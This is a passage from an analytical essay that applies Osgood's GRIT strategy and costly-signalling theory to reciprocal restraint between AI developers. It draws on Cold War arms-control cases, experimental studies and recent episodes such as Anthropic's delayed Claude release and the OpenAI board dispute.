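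The Cuban missile crisis had given both sides a strong reason to want calmer relations. Langner and Winter recall in *The Motivational Basis of Concessions and Compromise* that Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". By the summer of 1963 Moscow was also quarrelling openly with Beijing, which gave it another reason to improve relations with the West. A unilateral gesture in 1960, before the crisis, might have been received very differently.

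The treaty lasted, but the arms race continued. Both countries kept testing underground, and the Soviet missile force grew quickly through the rest of the decade. The exchange of gestures slowed in the autumn of 1963. Kennedy was assassinated that November, and Khrushchev was removed from office in October 1964. Langner and Winter note that his concessions over Cuba were one reason his opponents removed him. One critic complained that the Soviet Union had accepted every American condition and damaged its prestige. Reciprocating can be dangerous for a leader even when it is good for the country, and a chief executive who slows down in response to a rival might face a similar complaint from investors.

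### Gorbachev's moratorium and troop cuts, 1985 to 1988

On 29 July 1985, a few months after he became Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that his country would stop all nuclear tests. The halt would begin on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined it. The Reagan administration declined and invited Soviet observers to watch an American test.

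Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times. In the summer of 1986, the Soviet authorities also let American scientists from a private group set up seismic instruments near the main test site in Kazakhstan. The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the moratorium. After more than 18 months without a response in kind, the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, shortly after the first American test of that year.

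Gorbachev's test moratorium was closer in form to Osgood's rules than anything Kennedy did. Gorbachev announced the step, carried it out on schedule, continued it even though the United States did not reciprocate, and made it easier to verify as he went. But American officials had several reasons to discount it. They argued that the Soviet Union had finished a busy programme of tests just before it stopped, so the pause was only a small sacrifice. They wanted to continue testing for their own new weapons, and they doubted that anyone could detect every small Soviet explosion. They also remembered 1961, when the Soviet Union had ended an earlier informal moratorium with a large series of tests.

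Gorbachev's persistence with the moratorium did persuade some American politicians, but not those who decided whether to keep testing. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding most nuclear tests for a year, on condition that the Soviet Union also held back, but the measure did not become law. An AI company's restraint could likewise impress a rival's researchers without changing what the rival's board decides.

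Gorbachev's choice of which step to repeat also matters. Osgood advised varying the kind of step and the place, but Gorbachev spent 18 months offering a nuclear test halt to an administration that particularly wanted to test. He made more progress when he moved to other areas. Under the negotiated treaty of December 1987 on intermediate-range missiles, which included intrusive inspections, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In February 1988 he announced that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, and the last of them left a year later.

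Gorbachev took his largest unilateral step on 7 December 1988, when he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. The new American president, George H. W. Bush, ordered a policy review and did not respond for several months. In May 1989 Bush proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union reduce their troops in Europe to equal levels, and NATO put off a decision on new short-range missiles. A treaty on conventional forces followed in November 1990.

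Economic strain, the obvious rival explanation, explains why Gorbachev wanted to cut the army better than it explains how he did it. The Soviet economy could not easily support so large an army, and a government that has to cut its forces anyway reveals little about its intentions by cutting them. But Gorbachev could have kept the divisions and demanded an American withdrawal in return for removing them. Instead he gave them up publicly and took them from the places NATO feared most, which is easier to understand if he wanted to change Western opinion.

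The effect of the strategy is harder to separate from the effect of the change of leader. Gorbachev brought different advisers and aims, and he relaxed censorship and released political prisoners while making his military offers, so Western governments had much more evidence of his intentions than the arms initiatives alone. Reagan had also softened his tone towards Moscow in early 1984, before Gorbachev took office. The steps may have convinced Western leaders that the new leadership was sincere, but nobody can say whether the same steps would have worked under an unchanged leadership.

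### The nuclear initiatives of autumn 1991

The fastest exchange came at the end of the Cold War. On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He took bombers off alert and cancelled several missile programmes. He asked the Soviet Union to take comparable steps, but the main American withdrawals did not depend on its agreement.

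Gorbachev replied on 5 October, promising to destroy nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range missiles, take tactical weapons off ships, and stand down his own bombers. He went further than Bush had asked by adding a cut in strategic warheads and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. In January 1992 Bush announced another round of reductions, and Boris Yeltsin, the president of the new Russian state, replied with his own.

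Bidgood treats Bush, like Kennedy, as a user of GRIT. Bush's initiative partly fits the strategy, since he announced a unilateral policy and invited a response. But Osgood wanted the first step to be small, and Bush's removed whole classes of weapons from service. Bush could take such a large step because his side faced little danger. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved that summer, so many short-range weapons in Europe no longer had a plausible target.

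Washington also acted because the Soviet Union was breaking up, and American officials feared that nobody would control thousands of small warheads scattered across its republics. They wanted Moscow to bring those warheads back to Russia, and a treaty would have taken too long. Moscow had the same worry and very little money. The two governments had also just signed a strategic arms treaty in July, after nine years of talks. In terms of the two games, both sides already preferred mutual restraint, and each had good grounds to think that the other did. Bush's speech settled who would go first, which was useful but much easier than persuading an opponent to prefer restraint.

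The initiatives had no agreed inspections, and governments have disputed for years whether Russia finished the reductions it promised. This is an awkward precedent for an AI developer because it suggests that rivals can exchange large unilateral steps within days and then remain unsure whether the other side carried them out.

Gorbachev offered much the same halt to nuclear testing in 1985 and in 1991, which allows an unusual comparison of American responses. After the first offer, the United States kept testing. After the second, Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium in the autumn of 1992, which President Clinton later extended. By then, the American view of Moscow and the American need for new weapons had changed. The response may depend more on circumstances outside the initiator's control than on the form of the step it chooses.

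Relative power may be one of those circumstances. The United States had the stronger nuclear force in 1963 and was much the stronger state in 1991, and both times it got a public answer within about a week. Gorbachev started from a weaker position and waited much longer. Three cases can't establish a rule, but a plausible reason for the pattern is that observers readily take a weak party's concession as a sign that it had no choice. Langner and Winter quote Clark Clifford's 1946 advice to President Truman that Soviet leaders would regard compromise as weakness and respond with greater demands. They also recall Secretary of State Dean Rusk's remark, when Soviet ships turned back from Cuba, that the other side had "blinked".

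### Statistical studies and crises

Famous cases are a biased sample, because writers on GRIT discuss 1963 and 1991 while many small gestures that nobody answered have been forgotten. Studying the whole run of relations between rivals avoids some of this bias. In *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman examined forty years of relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Researchers in such studies score each reported act on a scale from hostile to friendly, then test whether one country's behaviour in one period predicts another's in the next, after accounting for the second country's own past behaviour.

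The evidence that Goldstein and Freeman assembled supports reciprocity among the three powers and counters critics who had questioned whether theories of reciprocal cooperation describe how countries behave. The finding is encouraging for GRIT but incomplete. A state that reciprocates will return hostile acts as well as friendly ones, so reciprocity can sustain an arms race or wind one down. An average over decades is also little evidence of how a state will respond to a first conciliatory step in the middle of a hostile period, which is the situation GRIT is designed for. A third power can also influence two others at once, as China did when its quarrel with Moscow gave both Beijing and Moscow reasons to improve relations with Washington.

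Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, compared such work with the laboratory studies and found that both favoured general reciprocity, with unilateral cooperative initiatives to break out of a pattern of mutual competition. This is a narrower endorsement than GRIT's supporters might want. It recommends unilateral steps to restart cooperation within an otherwise reciprocal policy, and it is compatible with giving up on a rival that never responds.

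The political scientist Russell Leng reached a similar view in *Interstate Crisis Behavior, 1816–1980* (1993), a survey of militarised crises. He compared states that bullied, states that gave way, and states that reciprocated, meaning they met threats firmly, returned cooperation, and sometimes offered a conciliatory step of their own. Reciprocating states had the best record of avoiding war without accepting a diplomatic defeat. Their conciliatory offers tended to work better after they had shown resolve. An opponent that has just seen a state stand firm is less likely to attribute that state's next concession to fear.

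Leng's finding is hard to reconcile with Osgood's warning that threats destroy the credibility of conciliatory gestures. The order may explain the difference, since a state can show firmness first and then openly change course. The experiment with the ten-point penalty is weak evidence in the same direction, because the benefit of retaliating soon faded.

Leaders' motives also vary, and a strategy that suits one may fail with another. Langner and Winter analysed government documents from 44 crises, half of which ended in war. Governments whose documents expressed more concern for friendly relations made more concessions, and those that expressed more concern for power made fewer. In a second study, both the motives and the concessions expressed in a diplomatic letter influenced participants' replies. The wording of a conciliatory step can therefore affect the response separately from the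 concession itself, although a laboratory study cannot show how large that effect would be on a government.

It is uncertain how far the lesson about prior resolve extends to AI. A state in a crisis can show resolve by moving troops, but a developer can only show that it is able to compete, for example by releasing a leading model before it slows. That makes rivals less likely to mistake its delay for technical failure, but the release may also speed up the race.

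## What makes a signal of restraint credible?

A conditional cooperator and an exploiter can announce a delay in the same words, calling it a step towards safety and inviting others to follow. Economists call such a statement cheap talk because the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act that conveys information because it requires a sacrifice that an insincere sender would not find worthwhile.

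The economist Michael Spence gave this idea its standard form in 1973, using job applicants. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, and every applicant claims to be able. But if able people find a degree easier to complete, an employer can sensibly pay graduates more, even if the degree taught them nothing useful. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) notes that Spence assumed education adds nothing to productivity. In Spence's model, a degree is informative only because less able people find it harder to get.

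### A cost that weighs more on the insincere

A large sacrifice can still convey nothing, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer delays its own model first, hoping to persuade its rival to slow down. The rival's slowdown is worth 10 to a developer that is a conditional cooperator and 15 to an exploiter, which would use the time to pull ahead. Each week of delay reduces the payoff of either kind of developer by 1.

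A cooperator would then delay for up to 10 weeks and an exploiter for up to 15. The exploiter can match any delay the cooperator is willing to make, so the rival can't tell them apart.

Now suppose each week of delay lowers the exploiter's payoff by 3, because the exploiter loses progress that it meant to use against the rival. The exploiter will delay for at most 5 weeks (15/3), while the cooperator will still delay for up to 10. Only the cooperator would choose a delay of more than 5 and less than 10 weeks, so a rival that sees a six-week delay can conclude that the developer is sincere.

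More generally, let a rival's slowdown be worth *V* to the developer and a week's delay cost it *c*, with the subscript C for a cooperator and E for an exploiter. A delay of *w* weeks separates the two if

*V*<sub>E</sub>/*c*<sub>E</sub> < *w* < *V*<sub>C</sub>/*c*<sub>C</sub>.

Such a delay exists only if *c*<sub>E</sub>/*c*<sub>C</sub> is greater than *V*<sub>E</sub>/*V*<sub>C</sub>. In the example, a week must cost the exploiter more than 1.5 times what it costs the cooperator. If the exploiter could secretly carry on half its work during the delay, its weekly cost would fall from 3 to 1.5. It could then hold out for 10 weeks, as long as the cooperator could, so no delay would tell them apart.

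Even when the signal succeeds, the six-week delay lowers a sincere developer's payoff by 6, out of the 10 it hopes to gain.

### Resolve and reassurance

Research on costly signals between states has mostly concerned resolve, meaning a state's willingness to fight. A signal of resolve can work even if it costs every state the same. In a border dispute, for example, a state that cares more about the territory will pay more to keep it, so even burning money could show how much a state cares.

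Reassuring a rival is harder, because a state or company has to show that it would not exploit the rival's restraint, and an exploiter may value that restraint more than a cooperator does. In the example, the exploiter was willing to pay 15 for it and the cooperator only 10, so burning money would favour the exploiter.

Restraint also makes the party that shows it more vulnerable. If the signal fails, a state that mobilised its army to show resolve is better prepared, while a developer that delayed a model is further behind. Offensive realists, who hold that states have to assume the worst about one another, argue that a conciliatory step is either too dangerous for a sincere state to take or so safe that a hostile state will copy it. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes this as a "Goldilocks problem". On the realists' view, the safe but convincing first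 step that Osgood wanted hardly ever exists.

### Four ways to pay

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make their intentions credible. They can tie their hands, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking, or sink costs by paying for something immediately, such as moving troops. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits this distinction with separating commitment from signalling, which scholars had often confused. A commitment changes a party's later incentives, while a pure signal only reveals the incentives it already had.

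Quek found two more kinds of cost by asking when the sender incurs a cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of cost | When does the sender pay? | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example for a developer that promises a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | It signs a contract to pay a large penalty if it releases the model early |
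| Sunk cost | At once | No | It deletes a half-trained model |
| Installment cost | Over time | No | It signs a fixed contract to pay outside inspectors every month |
| Reducible cost | At once | Yes, the sender recovers the cost by keeping its word | It leaves a deposit with a trustee, who returns it after the delay |

Tied hands and reducible costs are designed to burden insincere parties more, because only a party that breaks its word ends up bearing the cost. In the earlier example, a deposit of 16 would deter an exploiter that planned to take the rival's slowdown, worth 15, and then break its promise. A cooperator would get the whole deposit back, so it would cost the cooperator much less than a six-week delay. The deposit works only if somebody can detect a breach and keep the money.

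By contrast, sunk and installment costs separate the sincere from the insincere only if an exploiter loses more from the same act, as it did when it lost 3 from a week's delay. Installment costs have the further weakness that the sender may stop incurring them. Quek observes that such a signal may need some form of tied hands to support it.

Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, Quek counts the construction as a sunk cost and the upkeep as an installment cost. Delaying a model also combines costs, since the developer loses sales each week and may also lose its reputation if it releases early. The Georgetown University research centre CSET has applied the four categories to AI, and its examples include public commitments to test models (tying hands) and tools that account for chip use in data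 centres (installment costs). But CSET defines costly signals in general as acts for which the sender incurs a loss if it backs down. Strictly, that describes only tied hands, because a sunk cost is lost whether or not the sender backs down.

In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but they also run a greater risk of war, because a leader who has made it harder to back down may have to fight. Leaders in the model never bluff with either kind of signal. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) shows that bluffing becomes possible when one act both ties hands and sinks costs. Mobilisation does both, because it improves a state's chance of winning and costs money immediately.

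A developer that ties its hands by promising restraint risks being unable to speed up again when a rival races. A promise that covers only the present step, or lapses if the rival takes a specified action, limits this risk but gives the rival less assurance about what will happen after the step.

A party must also be able to make a binding promise. Schelling (1960) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a company's legal "right to be sued" is valuable because nobody would lend to a borrower if courts could not enforce its promises. He also described a kidnapper who would like to release his victim and a victim who would promise silence but has no way to make the promise binding, so they cannot make a bargain that both want. Two AI developers could be in a similar position if no court or regulator would enforce a promise to slow down.

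### Do people respond to costs as the theory predicts?

Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults recruited online. They read that one country had threatened war unless another left a disputed territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. Each person saw one kind of cost at one level, then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

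| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more credible only when the sender could recover it. With the other three kinds of cost, the low-cost threat was slightly less credible than the free one, though the differences could be due to chance. Quek connects this to Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve, because the sender could have paid more but didn't. High tied-hands and sunk costs clearly made the threat more credible. The evidence for installment costs was weaker, perhaps because people discount future payments.

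If people judge restraint in the same way, this is a difficulty for GRIT, which begins with small steps. A rival might reasonably wonder why a developer that claims to fear catastrophe is delaying its model by only two weeks. A small first step might be more credible with a refundable deposit attached. But the participants were judging threats of war whose costs were stated abstractly, and the effect may not carry over to promises of restraint. *Quick on the Draw*, a study of how Americans interpret costly signals, notes that most experiments have tested signals of resolve and few have tested reassurance.

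Ordinary Americans may also judge signals differently from the people who run governments and companies, though the evidence on this point is more encouraging. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, reports a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament and finds that tied hands and sunk costs both affected how leaders and the public judged resolve.

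The doctoral dissertation *Getting Your Message Across* argues that cost alone can't explain why policymakers believe some costly signals of reassurance and not others, and that they also look at whether the leaders sending the signal are risking their own political position. Khrushchev took that kind of risk with his concessions over Cuba. By this standard, a chief executive who slows down against the wishes of investors would be more convincing than one whose investors don't object, even if the delay costs both companies the same.

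### Kydd's model of reassurance

The political scientist Andrew Kydd offered a solution to the Goldilocks problem in work published in 2000 and 2005. In his model, each of two states is either a conditional cooperator or an exploiter, and knows its own type but not the other's. They choose simultaneously whether to cooperate, see what happened, and then choose again. The two rounds differ only in their stakes, with each first-round payoff equal to α times the corresponding second-round payoff. Yoder and Haynes illustrate the model with these second-round payoffs.

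| Outcome | Worth to a conditional cooperator | Worth to an exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the other defects | −1 | −1 |

An exploiter that cooperates in the first round gives up α, whatever the other side does. Against a cooperator it gets α instead of 2α, and against another exploiter it gets −α instead of 0. Its reward comes in the second round, when a cooperator that trusts it will cooperate again and the exploiter can take 2. If *t* is the probability that the other side is a conditional cooperator, the deception is worth 2*t* on average. An exploiter therefore stays honest about its type if

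α > 2*t*.

A conditional cooperator makes a different calculation. If the other side is also a cooperator, cooperating in the first round gains it α immediately and 2 in the second round. If the other side is an exploiter, it loses α. The risk is worth taking if *t*(α + 2) is greater than (1 − *t*)α, which for *t* below one half means

α < 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

The second limit is always higher than the first, so there is a range of stakes at which sincere parties will cooperate and exploiters won't. If each side initially sees a one-in-three chance that the other is sincere, the first-round stakes can be anywhere from two-thirds of the second-round stakes to twice as high. Kydd concluded that two sincere states can reassure each other however little they trust each other to begin with.

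The range becomes very narrow when trust is low. At a starting belief of one in ten, α has to lie between 0.20 and 0.25. A first step slightly too small attracts exploiters, and one slightly too large deters cooperators. No government or company knows its rival's beliefs precisely enough to stay within that range reliably. Kydd's two states also take their first steps at the same time, whereas an initiator that follows GRIT takes the first step alone and waits.

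Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, mostly undergraduates, who played for up to a dollar in the second round. The researchers assigned each player a type and told each pair the probability that a player was a cooperator (one-third, one-half or two-thirds). First-round stakes ranged from 0.2 to 2 times second-round stakes.

The mechanism worked in the direction Kydd predicted. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated in the first round were real cooperators, and at the highest stakes nearly 85% were. Players put more trust in cooperation when it was riskier. Pairs of cooperators were most likely to end up cooperating after a first round with intermediate stakes.

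But the effect was far smaller than the model predicts. With all levels of trust pooled, pairs of sincere players both cooperated in the second round at most slightly over 40% of the time. Even when each player had a two-thirds chance of being sincere, the highest rate was 54%. When the chance was one-third, 60–80% of sincere pairs failed to cooperate, even at intermediate stakes.

Many players were too pessimistic. In conditions where a cooperator should have cooperated in the first round, 43.4% defected, which could lose them money. In one high-trust condition, cooperating in the first round was worth 91 cents on average and defecting 65 cents. The defectors' trust also rose less after a partner cooperated (by 0.189, compared with 0.254 among players who had cooperated themselves), and they guessed their partner's type correctly less often (65% against 79%).

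Experienced policymakers may reason better than students, and Yoder and Haynes accept that the model might predict policymakers' behaviour more accurately. The results still suggest that an initiator should expect even a rival that wants mutual slowing to leave a well-designed step unanswered fairly often.

### Why several steps can do what one cannot

Schelling recommended dividing a large bargain into small ones. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each is tempted to let the other give first and then keep their own money. If they split the gift into many small contributions and take turns, neither ever has more than one contribution at risk, and each has a reason to keep the exchange going. Schelling also thought that a party with a record of small bargains is less likely to look desperate when it proposes a deal, because it has good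 reason to expect the other to meet it halfway.

Repetition also lets evidence accumulate. Imagine that a rival starts with a 30% belief that the initiator is sincere. A sincere initiator always takes the next step, and at each step half of the exploiters that have kept up the pretence so far are willing to copy it. By Bayes' rule, the rival's belief after the first step is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5) = 46%.

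Each further step halves the share of exploiters who remain, which doubles the odds that the initiator is sincere. The odds start at 3 to 7 and rise to 6 to 7 after the first step, 12 to 7 (63%) after the second and 24 to 7 (77%) after the third. Only the third step takes the belief past the 2/3 trust threshold in the earlier assurance game. These numbers are also invented, but they show how several steps can together be convincing when one alone would not be.

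The calculation assumes that the rival sees every step and knows how often an exploiter would copy it. It also assumes that each step is an independent test, which is harder to justify. An exploiter willing to copy the first step has probably decided that the eventual prize is worth the whole series. By the third step it has less left to give up and the prize is closer, so it has more reason to continue than at the start. Making each step larger than the last, as Osgood wanted, partly offsets this because the later steps require more sacrifice.

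Suppose instead that half the exploiters drop out at the first step and the rest copy every small step that follows. The rival's belief rises to 46% and stays there, however many steps the initiator takes. If all the exploiters copy the small steps, the belief stays at 30%. For it to pass 2/3, the rival would need to be sure that fewer than about 21% of exploiters were patient enough to copy the whole series.

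An exploiter can gain a lot from this kind of patience. If it loses 0.2 points on each small step in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, it can give up 0.6 points over three steps, win the rival's trust, and then gain 3 points (5 instead of 2) by racing when the rival takes the large step. A rival that expected half the exploiters to drop out at each small step would be 77% confident that the exploiter was sincere just before being betrayed.

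The rival can reduce this danger by increasing its own restraint gradually, so that an exploiter never gains much more from a single step than it has already given up. This helps less if one betrayal could settle the contest. Patell and Guest (2026) warn in *Demonstrating Restraint* that an aggressive state could feign restraint until powerful AI gave it a decisive advantage, and then break its word. The gains might be so large that no ordinary loss of money or reputation would deter it.

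A sincere initiator's goals may also change as its power grows. Patell and Guest point out that standard signalling models leave this out by treating a state's intentions as fixed. If a company's board replaces its chief executive after three honest steps, those steps are weaker evidence about the successor.

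## What makes an AI slowdown convincing or easy to dismiss?

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET made the first systematic attempt to apply the four kinds of cost to AI. They looked at military AI, the American government's promotion of "democratic AI", and how companies release large language models, the systems behind chatbots. One developer they studied had held back a finished model.

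### The four costs in an AI company

A developer ties its hands when it publishes a commitment with a date, such as a promise not to start a larger training run before 1 June, because anyone who learns of an earlier run can identify the breach. Promises that depend on a judgement are easier to escape. Anthropic has written, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". From 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but it left that judgement largely to itself, and in February 2026 it dropped the promise. Critics complained, but nobody could impose a penalty.

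Forgone release revenue is a sunk cost once the delay has passed, because the developer can't go back and win the customers who chose a rival in the meantime. CSET also counts it as an installment cost, because the developer keeps losing revenue for as long as it waits. The loss can be large, because a leading model earns much of its revenue in the few months before competitors match it. *The Deferral Trap* describes a recent example. In April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page account of a model called Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, because it judged the model's skill at cyberattacks too dangerous for general release.

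A lasting shift of staff and computing power to safety work is an installment cost, meaning one incurred over time, and outsiders may not notice if the developer stops providing those resources. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's joint head, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reports Leike's complaint that management had no intention of providing the promised resources. OpenAI then disbanded the team. It took Leike's resignation and public complaint for rivals who had seen the promise as evidence of restraint to learn that it had lapsed.

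No frontier developer appears to have tried the simplest form of reducible cost, a deposit that it would forfeit if it started a large training run before an agreed date. CSET's examples fit the term more loosely, and include investment in interpretable AI models. That investment may pay for itself later, but it would do so for an exploiter too, so it reveals less about a developer's intentions than a deposit would.

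Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that a company can send a cheap signal without changing its conduct, while a costly one may leave it unable to compete. If companies that restrain themselves lose their customers, the market ends up with companies that don't. A deposit partly avoids this problem because an honest developer gets it back.

### Anthropic's first Claude model

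Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company chose to use the model for safety research rather than release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

CSET read Anthropic's delay as a costly signal of restraint. In its view, Anthropic had given up revenue to encourage better industry norms and had shown it was willing to avoid the hasty corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to set off. CSET thought the "system card" OpenAI published with GPT-4, which described the model's risks and how OpenAI had tested for them, did less to convey a commitment to safety, partly because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it.

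According to NDTV, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that the company had feared starting an arms race. He said that waiting was "very commercially expensive" and probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, and he estimated that it gained the world a few months. But no rival reciprocated. Microsoft and Google both announced chatbots in February 2023, and Anthropic joined the competition a month later.

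Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude was a poor test of whether restraint spreads, because the company did almost none of what Osgood recommended. It didn't announce the delay in advance or invite anyone to match it, and it explained the delay publicly only as it was ending. Most of its rivals didn't know about the delay, so they could hardly have responded to it. Some outsiders have speculated that OpenAI employees did know of Claude's abilities, and that this helped prompt ChatGPT. The evidence for this is thin, but if it's true, the unreleased model added to the pressure to race.

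A well-informed rival would also have had grounds for doubt. Anthropic gave up sales but kept the model for its own research, so development could continue. The document that explains the delay also argues that safety research requires work on the most advanced models, which implies that Anthropic meant to keep up. Critics say its leaders also gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only second-best models. It later released models it described as advancing the frontier. Anthropic had never published such a limit, so outsiders had no written commitment to hold it to.

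### The dispute on OpenAI's board

Toner was on OpenAI's board when CSET published the study in October 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was angry that she had criticised the company and praised Anthropic while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote in an email quoted by Futurism.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, took a similar view of the study. In sworn testimony from October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he recalled that the study praised Anthropic, and he called publishing it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member. He had discussed Toner's removal with Altman and at one point supported it.

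Toner says that Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board while they were already discussing whether to fire him. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* reports that directors compared notes and concluded that he had misrepresented their views to one another. Altman reportedly admitted to being "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating them. The board fired him in November 2023, but he returned within five days and Toner left. ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims 'toxic atmosphere' and 'outright lying' prompted Altman coup* reports that OpenAI has disputed her account, citing a later review of the dismissal.

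The study was therefore only one cause of the dispute, and Toner denied that the board had wanted to slow OpenAI's work, as Robison (2023) reports in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*. The episode still matters for reciprocation because the second link in the chain requires people inside a rival company to recognise and credit the initiator's restraint. When an OpenAI director did so publicly, in a study that also criticised OpenAI, the company's chief executive and chief scientist responded with hostility. An employee who privately thinks a competitor's delay is sincere may decide to keep quiet.

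### Five reasons to discount a pause

A rival that sees a pause has to ask how likely an insincere developer would have been to pause as well. Suppose the rival gives a 30% chance that the developer is sincere. After a serious accident, a sincere developer might pause nine times in ten and an insincere one eight times in ten, because customers and regulators demand it. The rival's belief rises only to

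(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 33%.

Without an accident, perhaps four in ten sincere developers and one in ten insincere ones would pause. Pauses would be rarer, but the same calculation then gives a 63% chance that a developer who pauses is sincere, so a pause would be much stronger evidence of sincerity than one that follows an accident.

Several of the pauses of 2026 followed incidents, so rivals could dismiss them as damage control. A pause is more convincing if it continues after the fault is fixed. A developer that only wants to fix the fault will restart once it has done so and will leave unrelated projects running, whereas one that wants a slower race has reason to extend the pause to work the incident didn't touch and to say what it would accept from others in return. A pause is also more convincing if the developer named the trigger before the incident.

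A developer that says it is slowing down out of caution may instead have fallen behind, or lack the chips to train or serve a larger model. Independent test results for the model it is holding back would answer the suspicion that it has fallen behind. On this point the Mythos Preview case is stronger than that of the first Claude, because Anthropic published detailed evidence that the later model existed and what it could do. That evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic had enough chips to offer the model to everybody, since a company short of chips would also limit access. A rival could learn more by watching what happens when new data centres open. If access widens as soon as there is capacity, with no change in the safeguards, the limits were probably due to a chip shortage.

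Outsiders can also attribute a company's warnings to financial interest, because calling its technology dangerous advertises how powerful it is. A commentator's essay, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, points out that in 2026 Anthropic raised money at a higher valuation than OpenAI's, filed to go public, and then warned that the technology might be getting too dangerous to keep building. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) likewise sets the companies' warnings beside the enormous growth of their business. The order of events doesn't settle whether a warning is sincere, since a sincere company also needs capital. A sacrifice that lowers the share price would be more convincing. For example, the company could state in its investor documents that it will hold back a profitable product, and estimate the lost revenue. This would cost it money just when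 it is seeking investment. A warning that leaves the sales forecast unchanged is weaker evidence because it costs the company nothing.

When a developer asks for regulation, competitors ask who would bear the burden. Large companies can afford tests and lawyers that small ones can't, and a rule that keeps companies in their current positions benefits the leader. A sincere developer should be willing to follow the proposed rule before it becomes law, and to support a version that limits its largest projects more than anyone else's. Making enemies is weaker evidence of sincerity. Amodei has said that Anthropic's views on chip policy made some of its suppliers very angry, which is a disadvantage for the company. But the restrictions Anthropic has argued for on exports of advanced chips to China also hold back its Chinese competitors.

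The hardest suspicion to answer is that the research continued under another name. Anthropic's account of its work shows how easily this could happen without anyone lying. It counts "alignment capabilities", methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless, as safety research, and accepts that such methods are often economically valuable. It also mentions a debate over whether one of them, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, was "really" safety research. A developer could move half its staff into this category during a pause and come out with a better product. Rivals couldn't detect this from job titles. They could learn more from total computing use, if they could see it, and from the first model after the pause. If that model is as capable as the earlier trend predicted, the pause probably didn't slow the work much.

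These tests take time, and an initiator can't speed up most of them. A rival that has to wait for the next model or data centre may need a year to judge a two-month pause.

### Why a warning can look like a manoeuvre

Developers often justify a pause by pointing to evidence of danger, but a rival can discount that evidence too. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines this problem by modelling two competing labs. Each lab has a private early-warning system, such as a set of tests for dangerous behaviour, and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to disclose its warning evidence to the other.

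A lab that frightens a rival into starting a safety project gains ground while the rival is busy, so it has a motive to exaggerate the danger, and the rival knows this. Suppose, for illustration, that the danger has a 10% chance of being real, and that an honest lab always reports a real danger and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. A rival that trusts the lab should raise its estimate from 10% to 69% after a report. If the rival instead sees a 40% chance that the lab would report a danger whatever its tests found, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to 43%, and the same report should raise the estimate only to 21%. A rival that would start a safety project at 50% would act on the warning in the first case and ignore it in the second.

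The model's first result is a trap in which both labs, afraid of losing their position, require too high a level of risk before they act. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action. The model's term for this is hysteresis, which in physics describes a system whose state depends on its history as well as present conditions.

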